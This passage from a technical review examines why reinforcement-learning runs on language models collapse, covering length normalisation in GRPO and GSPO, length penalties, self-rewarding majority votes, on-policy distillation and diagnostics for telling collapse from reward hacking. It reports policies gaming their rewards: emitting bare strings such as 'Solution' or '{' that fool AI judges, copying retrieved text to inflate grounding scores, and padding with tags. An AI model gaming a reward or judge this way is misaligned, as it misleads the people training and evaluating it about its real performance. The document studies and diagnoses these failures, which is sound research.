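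Dividing by response length, which lengthens wrong answers, can also sharply shorten responses when correct answers dominate the updates. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses grew under GRPO and shrank sharply under GSPO. They explain that GSPO clips whole responses and, with a raised upper limit, discards more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining updates therefore come mainly from correct answers, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

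Their fix multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. It kept responses long and raised the average score from 43.6 to 45.6 percent. Training on an additional set of harder mathematics problems also prevented the shrinkage under GSPO, but the average score was again 43.6 percent. The model scored 39.2 percent before training, so its task performance improved even with what they call "response length collapse".

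### Penalties on the length of wrong answers

Trainers often reward brevity because long reasoning takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested 11 reward configurations on Qwen3-1.7B over 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt. In the main comparison, correct answers received a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, and wrong answers received a length penalty with weight *β*. By the paper's criterion, a lasting drop in accuracy counts as a collapse only if reasoning on MATH-500 also falls below 500 tokens.

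Each entry below gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent, followed by the mean number of tokens. The token counts include the written solution after the reasoning, so they exceed 500 even in collapsed runs. Before training, the model scored 88.8 percent with a mean of 5,553 tokens.

| Step | *β* = 0, first seed | *β* = 0, second seed | *β* = 0.01 | *β* = 0.05 | *β* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
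| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. The paper concludes that such penalties are a primary cause of collapse, and that leaving them out is necessary but not sufficient for stability.

The sweep supports this less well than it first appears to. It has one run at each of three penalties and two runs with no penalty, and four of the five collapsed. If the penalty had no effect, there would be a 40 percent chance that the only surviving run was one without a penalty. The run with the heaviest penalty also took the longest to collapse, and the second seed with no penalty closely tracked the run at 0.01.

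Even the run that did not collapse did badly on the harder problems in OlympiadBench, where its score fell from 55.3 percent before training to 33.2 percent. Three configurations that did collapse scored between 30 and 33 percent. Collapse was defined using MATH-500, so the definition did not capture most of this decline.

### What normalisation does to a small penalty

The paper bases its explanation on GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group with both correct and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards, so a small length penalty pushes only slightly but steadily towards shorter answers. In a group where every answer is wrong, only length makes the rewards differ. Suppose eight wrong answers have 4,000 tokens and eight have 4,100. With a penalty of 0.01 times the fraction of the 8,192-token limit used, their rewards differ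 by about 0.00012. After the division, the shorter answers have an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, the same as if the shorter answers had been correct.

This explains why a tiny weight can matter. As the lengths become more similar, the effect of each extra token on the advantage grows without limit. The advantages themselves cannot grow towards infinity, as the paper claims, because with 16 rollouts none can exceed √15, or about 3.9.

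Normalisation similarly magnifies reward differences in groups where every answer is correct and only the brevity bonus varies. These groups are probably more common in this experiment than all-wrong groups. If every problem had an 88.8 percent chance of success, about 15 percent of groups would be entirely correct, whereas even a problem with a 20 percent chance produces an all-wrong group only 2.8 percent of the time. By the normalisation argument, brevity bonuses should therefore cause trouble as well, which fits the collapse of the second seed.

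The printed reward formula also contradicts the analysis, which assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward. The formula subtracts *β*(1 − ℓ/*L*) from the reward for wrong answers, where ℓ is the length and *L* the limit, so the shortest wrong answers lose the most. If the code matched the formula, the penalty would have pushed wrong answers to become longer, and the proposed explanation could not be right. Training also collapsed with GRPO-LEAD, whose printed formula gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. A run with no length term for any answer kept its accuracy at 88.8 percent. Together, the results are stronger evidence against length rewards in general than against length penalties on wrong answers.

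### An adaptive brevity bonus

The paper's own method, ACOER, gives wrong answers no length penalty and adjusts the bonus for correct ones during training. It measures length against a budget of 85 percent of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02, grows by 2 percent at a time while accuracy holds, and shrinks by 5 percent at a time if accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps.

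ACOER finished at 88.4 percent on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a 62 percent reduction, but accuracy on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. The result comes from one run, and one of two seeds without adaptation also avoided collapse. Lowering the bonus's weight has no effect in groups where every answer is correct, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so the adjustment can reduce the bonus's effect only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

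*DAPO* avoids much of this problem despite penalising long wrong answers. Its penalty starts only at 16,384 tokens, so it cannot push answers towards zero length, and its dynamic sampling discards the all-correct and all-wrong groups, where small length differences have the most effect. Adding that filter to runs with the rewards that caused collapse would directly test the normalisation argument. Five seeds with the filter and five without would take about 480 GPU-hours, at about 48 per run.

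### Shrinkage without a length reward

Response length can also collapse when the reward does not depend on it. In *RPO*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using plain GRPO with a batch size of 18, and response length collapsed around iteration 200. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six test sets fell from 43.4 percent before training to 34.8 percent, while the 7-billion-parameter model's fell by only 1.9 points.

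With a batch size of 576, the smaller model instead improved to 49.1 percent, averaged over three training runs. If batch size counts rollouts, those runs made about 290 updates in four passes through the 7,000 training problems, well past iteration 200. Small batches make each update noisier, which may explain the difference, but Yi and colleagues ran the small-batch experiment only once.

The length limit may have contributed. Responses from the smaller model averaged about 2,690 tokens under a limit of 4,096, so some probably reached it. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that a limit acts as an implicit length penalty, because shorter responses are more likely to finish and be scored. In their runs, finishing sooner coincided with better accuracy. In a noisy run, the policy might shorten its reasoning too much, though neither team tested this.

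Plain GRPO also shrank responses to nearly nothing in the audio-reasoning experiment. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward was the log-probability that the model gave to a reference answer. Reasoning became shorter and then returned to its earlier length on tasks with checkable answers, but on other tasks it fell to about 10 tokens and stayed there. The paper does not fully explain the drop, but notes that shorter reasoning initially tended to earn more reward.

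A drop in length can precede the loss of accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on a single example for which bare answers earned high rewards. Mean length fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, mostly within the first 20 steps, and accuracy on five mathematics tests declined afterwards. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), responses shrank further with one of the AI graders, from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

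## Runs in which the reward paid for degenerate output

A single-token response can earn the most reward, even though it looks like the product of a broken run. In each of the following cases, degenerate or lower-quality text scored well as it came to dominate the model's outputs. The rewards came from an AI judge, agreement among the model's own answers or its confidence in them, a teacher model, and a hand-written formula.

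### Judges that accept empty answers

Fixed rules grade free-form answers poorly, so some training runs use a second language model to compare each response with a reference answer and reply yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a policy this way, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Early in training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed there, while the policy moved sharply away from the reference model. The policy often wrote only "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", which the judge kept marking correct.

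They then tested other judges on ten responses of this kind. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts such a response. Over five sets of questions, it came to:

| Judge | Average (percent) | Worst case (percent) |
|---|---|---|
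| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, trained as a judge) | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM (7B, the repaired judge) | 0.1 | 2.9 |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the flaw. On 2,500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts had a consistency of 0.95 with GPT-4o's. But normal responses contain an attempt at the problem, and a policy in training can start producing responses that do not.

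Among the Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty answers than those with 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. Consistent with this explanation, leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the errors substantially. Asking the judge to reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts did not reliably help.

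To repair the judge, they took 20,000 training examples, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to 160,000 existing examples, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to produce Master-RM. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on the 160,000 examples alone, already showed most of the improvement. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training the model as a judge, although the trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained one. Adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors. Master-RM still agreed well with human graders on normal responses (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

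These rates cover ten known strings. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, describes an attack that searches a judge's output distribution for new strings. The attack pushed false-positive rates above 90 percent on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, though more realistic strings raised them less. Adding judges has limited benefit because their errors are correlated. Nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones would.

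An agent can also fool a judge by giving it too much text. In reinforcement learning experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), a search agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which the judge accepted. Adding a general style check stopped this.

### Which loophole a policy finds

More recent judges still vary widely in how often they accept such strings. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 meaningless or manipulative strings on 471 mathematics problems. Of two models released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7 percent of the problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2 percent. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent, "True" on 0.4 percent and none of the other strings.

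A policy can learn to exploit such a string only if it sometimes writes it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a string's exposure as the number of rewarded copies to expect per training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p̂* is the share of responses that consist of the string, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate. With 256 responses per step, a string that the policy writes 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time but the policy writes only 0.3 percent of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

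The experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct against seven judges, each run lasting 300 steps. Without prior fine-tuning on them, the model produced degenerate strings of the kinds studied in only 19 of 174,760 responses, or fewer than 0.03 per step, so 33 of the runs began with a short fine-tuning stage that planted the strings. In twelve of those 33 runs, the model ended up exploiting the judge. The first string to take hold had the highest exposure in all twelve, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six.

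In these runs, a string had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. Unless the model began producing the string more often than it naturally does, collecting even 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps. A badly flawed judge can therefore be used for a whole run without causing collapse. The policy trained by Zhao and colleagues must have found its loophole much sooner, perhaps because many ordinary solutions begin with "Let's solve this problem step by step" and the policy only had to stop there.

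Exposure also helps explain why one run fails when a similar one does not. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B judged answers to hard problems, the policy exploited it with one seed out of three. That was the only seed for which the planting had given one of the judge's weak spots a high exposure. A version of the same model fine-tuned as a verifier failed with all three seeds, although it judged ordinary answers more accurately (97.9 percent against 93.3 percent).

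All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This fits with how GRPO gives larger advantages to rarer successes. An accepted "{" gets an advantage of +1.73 if the judge accepts two of eight responses, but only +0.77 if it accepts five, as it might on an easy problem.

Blocking a single string is a weak defence. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the previously dominant string. Another string became dominant, delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

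### Models that reward themselves

Reference answers are expensive, so several teams have tried rewards that need none. The most common is a majority vote. The policy answers a problem several times, and each response that gives the most common answer scores 1:

$$r_i=\mathbb{1}\big[a_i=\text{the most common of }a_1,\dots,a_G\big]$$

Suppose five of eight responses answer 12 and three answer 15. If the reward goes to the majority answer, GRPO gives the first five an advantage of +0.77 and the other three −1.29, whichever answer is right. Once the policy always gives the same answer, every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer correct a mistake.

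Majority voting works as a reward when the most common answer is usually right. A policy that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time can rise to 100 percent, but one that gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time can fall to zero. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy trained this way converges to its first majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more probable.

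Other rewards measure the model's confidence. Self-certainty averages, over all tokens in a response, the distance between a uniform distribution and the policy's next-token distribution:

$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(-\ln V-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v}\ln \pi_t(v)\Big)$$

where *L* is the length of the response, *V* is the size of the vocabulary and π_t(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. With four candidate tokens, four equal probabilities score 0, while probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

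He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote in one run and the true answers in another. At first the two runs did about equally well on competition problems. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the rewards agreed less and less with the truth. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, but training eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

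They also compared five rewards, tuning the settings for each:

| Reward | What scores well | How the run deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common answer | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Distributions far from uniform | Slow loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the sampled tokens | Repetition |
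| Token-level entropy | A low average next-token entropy | Repetition |

The formulas explain the last three rows. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003, so shorter responses get a higher reward. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes that advantage but rewards padding. For example, if 100 tokens of reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.5 and the model then repeats a phrase for 900 tokens at −0.01 each, the average rises to −0.06.

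Averaging a confidence reward over length may not cure its bias towards brevity, although He, Zuo and colleagues expected that it probably would. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems with four confidence rewards, all averaged over length. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, whereas they stayed at about 5,300 with a reward for passing tests. The measured rate of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 for the test-based run.

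Averaging confidence over tokens cannot stop a model from discarding text that is less certain than the rest, because discarding it raises the average. In a long solution, such text includes passages where the model tries an idea or changes course, since the next token is hard to predict there. The measured density of words associated with reasoning did fall in the confidence-trained runs, from 12.5 to about 5.

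The token-level entropy run scored 16.6 percent on a programming benchmark at step 30, above the 15.4 percent that the test-based run reached at step 100. Part of that gain may have come from the length limit of 8,192 tokens. Early responses averaged 7,300 tokens, so many must have come close to the limit, and shortening them would have let more finish. The self-certainty run fell to 9.3 percent by step 200.

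The starting model affects how long self-generated rewards continue to track correctness. When rewards were set by majority vote, those of Llama 3.1 8B had almost no relation to correctness by step 40, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, agreement between the rewards and the true answers stayed above 80 percent throughout. Across seven models, He, Zuo and colleagues found that those whose rewards stayed accurate longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

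### Why more problems can be worse

Surprisingly, majority-vote training was more stable on small sets of problems than on large ones. He, Zuo and colleagues ran 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 32 problems in each batch. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more began to earn reward for wrong answers. They used three seeds each at sizes of 32, 128 and 512. The model collapsed in none of the three runs with 32 problems and in all three with 512. If size had made no difference, the three collapses among those six runs would all fall on the larger set one time in 20.

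Training on a small set of problems did not stop the policy from earning reward for wrong answers. One test used 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, every vote was wrong and the vote reward was still approaching its maximum, yet accuracy on competition problems had improved. The researchers suggest that training on a small set makes the policy memorise answers to those problems with little effect elsewhere, while a large set shifts the whole policy. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the reference model as the one trained on 32.

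Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation of why a large set might pull all answers towards a single value. Each problem in the simplest version has two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy gives plus with probability *p*, which depends on a logit *z* through *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). With three samples per problem and a majority vote, the average push on the logit is proportional to

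$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so training moves the model towards the answer it already gives more often on each problem. With GRPO, the push is 1.41 times as large at every value of *p*.

Problems also share the network's weights. Some changes to the weights raise the logit of plus on every problem at once, as a general preference for one number or format might. Ding combines the two effects:

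$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where *η* is the step size, *N* is the number of problems, *λ* is how strongly each problem depends on the shared direction, and ⟨*F*⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second does not, because every problem contributes to the shared direction.

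Suppose half of the problems start at *z* = 0.5 and half at −0.5, so their pushes of +0.058 and −0.058 cancel. Chance variation in sampling then raises *z* by 0.1 for all of them. The pushes become +0.067 and −0.047, and the net positive push increases the shared shift. If the problems had started at 2 and −2, the same shift would have produced pushes of +0.076 and −0.084, and the net negative push would have counteracted it. A shared shift grows when the model gives its preferred answer a probability below 0.79 (|*z*| < 1.32) and shrinks when the probability is higher.

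Training is therefore a race. Each problem becomes more confident and eventually stops amplifying the shift, but with more problems this takes longer. The shift wins if the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^\ast/F(a)]}$$

Here *δ* is the size of the initial accident, *a* is the initial size of the logits, and *F*\* ≈ 0.096 is the maximum of *F*. The critical number is lower when problems are more strongly coupled, when the model starts out less certain, and when the sampling noise is larger. Because of the logarithm, the noise matters much less than the coupling.

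In simulations, collapse began when *λ*²*N* ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)] reached about 2.6. With *λ* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, the critical *N* is therefore about 510, close to the simulated midpoint of 536. Doubling *λ* would lower it to about 130. These values resemble the sizes of 512 and 128 in the language-model experiment only by coincidence, since nobody has measured *λ* in that model.

Near the critical number, simulated runs with identical settings ended differently because of sampling noise alone. The probability of collapse rose from zero to one as *N* increased by a factor of three or four. The asynchronous GRPO runs of Song and colleagues went from not collapsing to collapsing much more abruptly, within a 25 percent change in their settings.

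Ding also trained a small Transformer to classify whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. In a version designed to remove the shared direction, no run collapsed. When Ding added a shared direction back, runs collapsed again, and nearly every run did when that direction was strong. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network.

The formula was less useful for prediction. Estimates from the untrained network matched the outcome in 71 percent of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. One configuration that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. A bonus for balancing the two answers kept the network from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed some other pattern unrelated to the task.

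Ding did not test a pretrained language model. A first step would be to check whether the wrong answers from the 512-problem runs concentrate on a few values across unrelated problems, which would support the shared-shift account. If each problem instead settles on its own wrong answer, ordinary reinforcement of early mistakes would be the better explanation.

### A teacher that scores loops highly

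On-policy distillation trains a small student model on its own responses, with a larger teacher scoring every token. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, treat this as reinforcement learning in which the teacher is the reward model. The advantage of a token *y* after the text *h* is

$$A=\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid h)-\ln\pi_{\text{student}}(y\mid h)$$

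so a token gains when the teacher finds it more probable than the student does. The method does not use GRPO's groups, but the update has the same kind of clipping.

In their failed setting, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The loss and the advantages settled as smoothly as in a successful run with other models, so those curves gave no warning. The outputs on competition mathematics were very different:

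| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Truncated (percent) | Severely repetitive (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before training | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after training | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

Accuracy rose from near zero, so the run did not collapse in the sense of losing earlier performance, but nearly every response reached the 8,192-token limit.

The cause was visible before training. Cui, Yan and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by average advantage and divided them into ten groups. In the failed setting, the highest-ranked groups contained far more overlong and repetitive responses, and almost none of their answers were correct. In the successful setting, the highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct. The failed student thus learned to write what its teacher scored highly, although the teacher almost never wrote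 such text.

The advantage formula may explain this. The teacher's score measures whether a token is a likely continuation, and one more repetition is a likely continuation of a loop. If the student gives an ordinary reasoning token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the advantage is −0.92. In a loop, where both models can predict the next token, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 give an advantage of +0.01. A response of 500 such reasoning tokens averages −0.92, but adding 7,500 looping tokens would bring the average to −0.05. The update then makes the reasoning tokens less likely and barely changes the probability of the looping ones.

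Excluding truncated responses from the update let the run recover. At first the student behaved as it had before, because few responses reached the length limit. As truncated responses became common, the exclusion removed more of them and the trend reversed. Average accuracy on four competition sets rose from 10.2 percent to 13.2 percent, even though only about 10 percent of responses still contributed to training. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 points. The exclusion helped by removing a reward for loops, whereas the same kind of masking in *DAPO* had removed a penalty on them, because truncated answers scored badly there.

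The problem did not occur when the student had first been trained to imitate worked examples, and accuracy reached 16.4 percent. This student rarely produced long loops, so the teacher had few to reinforce. It was also a stronger model from the start, so its higher score isn't a fair measure of the remedy's effect.

### A search agent paid for good habits

Before the entropy experiments described earlier, Verma trained the search agent with a reward made of five parts:

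$$r=\text{F1}+w_g\,\text{grounding}-w_c\,\text{cost}-w_r\,\text{redundancy}-w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. Grounding measures how many of the answer's words appear in the retrieved passages. The other terms penalise frequent searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The weights *w* set how much each term counts. Because the terms are added together, a wrong answer copied from a retrieved passage still earns the full grounding reward.

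At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on an average of 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. The grounding score was about 88 percent, and the agent was making about one search per question. Verma describes the exploit as searching a lot while looking well grounded, but the low search count suggests that the agent searched once and copied words from what it found.

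At step 1,302, responses grew until they hit the length limit and the training score itself collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, and the collapse returned at step 1,416. (Elsewhere, Verma describes step 1,302 as the point where reward and accuracy parted, but by the timeline they had parted by step 1,000.)

Verma concludes that the form of the reward caused the collapse. The evidence for reward hacking at step 1,000 is good, because the score rose while the answers got worse. The evidence about step 1,302 is weaker. The second collapse shows that a longer limit didn't fix the problem, but it doesn't show what caused it. A policy that exploits its reward should keep a high score, but this policy's score fell, so training may have broken down after the reward hacking.

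Verma's remedy was to make the other four parts depend on correctness:

$$r=\text{F1}+\text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\cdot(\text{the other four parts})$$

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). The multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when it is 0.5, and 0.73 when it is 1. A wrong answer with no correct words now earns nothing for grounding. It also escapes every penalty, so twenty useless searches before such an answer cost nothing. On tasks where nearly every answer is wrong, the multiplier switches off the other four parts almost entirely, and Verma recommends teaching the model by imitation first.

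Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. However, a later comparison run with the plain sum and no gate got worse but survived. It apparently used Clip-Cov, the method for controlling entropy, which may have prevented the breakdown at step 1,302 without making the reward any harder to exploit. Another comparison run, rewarded for F1 alone with no points for good habits, collapsed into excessive searching, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. Removing the exploitable parts of the reward was therefore not enough to keep training stable.

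## How to tell a collapse from reward hacking

Verma's search agent first earned more reward for worse answers, and later its reward collapsed too. Several tests can help tell these two failures apart, but each can mislead.

### Conditions for each diagnosis

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal definition of reward hacking, due to Skalse and colleagues, that compares two policies. Let *J*(π) be the average proxy reward that policy π earns and *J*\*(π) its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ with

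$$J(\pi)<J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi)>J^*(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. This is a property of the rewards, and most imperfect rewards probably have it for some pair of policies. Whether a particular run made such a move is a separate question. The evidence for reward hacking is strong when:

- the proxy reward rises or holds steady while true performance falls;
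- the new behaviour earns more than the behaviour it replaced;
- correcting the reward, with the optimiser unchanged, removes the behaviour.

In an optimisation failure, the degenerate text earns less proxy reward than the earlier text did, and true performance falls too. Fixing the optimiser or the numerics removes the problem without changing the reward function. The zero-mismatch control is an example, since it changed only the sampling software.

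Of these tests, comparing the rewards for the old and new behaviours takes the least compute, because it needs no further training. It only requires using the training reward to score a few hundred outputs from the failed model and from an earlier checkpoint.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits reward hacking well. The team trained Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. In runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy filled its responses with extra brackets and HTML tags. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5 percent accuracy to 1.9 percent. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead,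 the same unregularised training raised its accuracy to 72.9 percent.

| Test | Reward hacking | Optimisation failure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rises or holds | Falls | It can keep rising early in a breakdown |
| Held-out accuracy | Falls while the reward does not | Falls with the reward | Sparse evaluations can hide the order of events |
| Reward for failed and earlier outputs | Failed outputs earn more | Failed outputs earn less | The result depends on which earlier outputs are used |
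| Gradient norm | Can rise | Often surges | It can rise in both |
| Correcting only the reward | Removes the failure | Leaves the failure | A new reward also changes the updates |
| Correcting only the optimiser | Leaves the loophole open | Removes the failure | Restraining the policy can also delay hacking |

### Why the tests can mislead

A short observation window can make a collapse look like reward hacking. In Deng and colleagues' search-agent run, the reward was still rising at step 100, although the collapse had already begun. Someone who stopped the run there and found some nonsense in the outputs might have concluded that the nonsense was raising the reward.

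Infrequent evaluation causes a similar problem. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose separate diagnostics for failures that look alike on a reward curve. Their test for hacking compares how quickly the training reward and the held-out reward approach their final levels. For each curve, they measure progress as

$$u(t)=\frac{R(t)-R_0}{R_\infty-R_0}$$

where *R*₀ is the fitted starting level and *R*∞ the fitted final level. In a healthy run, the two values of *u* should rise together. They trained three models on school arithmetic, and two of them showed what the team calls the hacking signature when groups had only four rollouts. But the reward checked the final answer against the known solution, so a loophole is not the most likely explanation. The team evaluated the models only every 100 steps, and it blames this for the poor fit of several held-out curves.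 Ordinary overfitting could also make held-out progress lag.

The same measure can miss real hacking. For example, if the training reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while true accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at the same relative pace, both values of *u* go from 0 to 1 together and the run looks healthy. The unscaled curves would show the problem. Ghosh and colleagues also propose a test for instability, but all their language-model runs were stable, so it has not been tried on a real breakdown.

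When a reward has several parts, the total can rise while one part falls. If the average correctness score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the formatting score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the total rises by 0.2. Plotting each part separately makes the drop visible. Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder version, in which a small model concentrated on formatting and finished at 52.1 percent accuracy, compared with 56.2 percent under their method. They regard this as a kind of reward hacking, but the model's true performance had improved greatly, since its accuracy started at 3.0 percent.

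A successful fix can also suggest the wrong cause. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients to steer training towards regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the reward. With the same flawed judge, it raised the larger policy's final accuracy from 1.9 to 67.8 percent, and a KL penalty raised it to 55.5 percent. Both methods change the optimiser, but the failure they prevented was reward hacking. Restraining a policy can keep it from exploiting a flaw in the reward even when the flaw is still there. Making the updates more accurate, for example by matching the sampler to the trainer, shouldn't have that effect, so it is a better test for an optimisation failure.

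A change that slows learning can seem to postpone a failure, so Park and Chang recommend comparing runs at equal training scores instead of equal step counts. Correcting the reward can also make scores more varied. Partial credit, for instance, leaves fewer groups in which every rollout gets the same score. If a breakdown disappears under a new reward, the cause may therefore have been too little variation in scores rather than reward hacking.

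### A reward for short text that ended in random numbers

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was minus the distance from that length:

$$r=-\,|20-\text{number of characters}|$$

Before the model had seen 1 percent of the data, it was answering every prompt with random numbers up to its 256-token limit. The reward and its spread within groups both stopped changing. The author calls this reward hacking.

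The reward formula makes it doubtful that this was reward hacking. A 20-character reply earns 0, even if it is nonsense, whereas a 256-character reply earns −236. An obvious hack would have been to write 20 random characters, but the model settled on text that was far too long, which the reward penalised heavily.

Still, the digits may have earned more reward than the text they replaced. The spread in reward within groups fell to zero, so all eight completions had the same number of characters, which fits one digit per token. English text has roughly four characters per token, so 256 tokens of it would earn about −1,000. If the model began with long summaries and rarely stopped before the limit, switching to digits would have raised its reward considerably. If its summaries were usually under about 45 words, the switch lowered its reward, and training had broken down. The average reward in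 the first few steps would show which happened.

In either case, a loophole had little to do with why the model got stuck. Once every completion had the same length, every advantage was zero, and only the KL penalty still changed the policy. According to *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), one group with identical scores does not establish a collapse, because later samples may restore the variation. Here the variation never returned. The measured distance from the reference model fell back to about 0.05, but the text did not recover. After a long string of digits, the reference model probably also gives more digits a high probability, so the penalty for continuing is small.

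The author suggests a larger model, a better prompt, a lower token limit and a stronger KL penalty. None of these would change the length reward, so if one of them led to 20-character summaries, that would be further evidence that the main problem was in the search for a good policy. The author also suggests a penalty for incoherent text, which would address the separate loophole for short nonsense.

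### Hacking that leads to a breakdown

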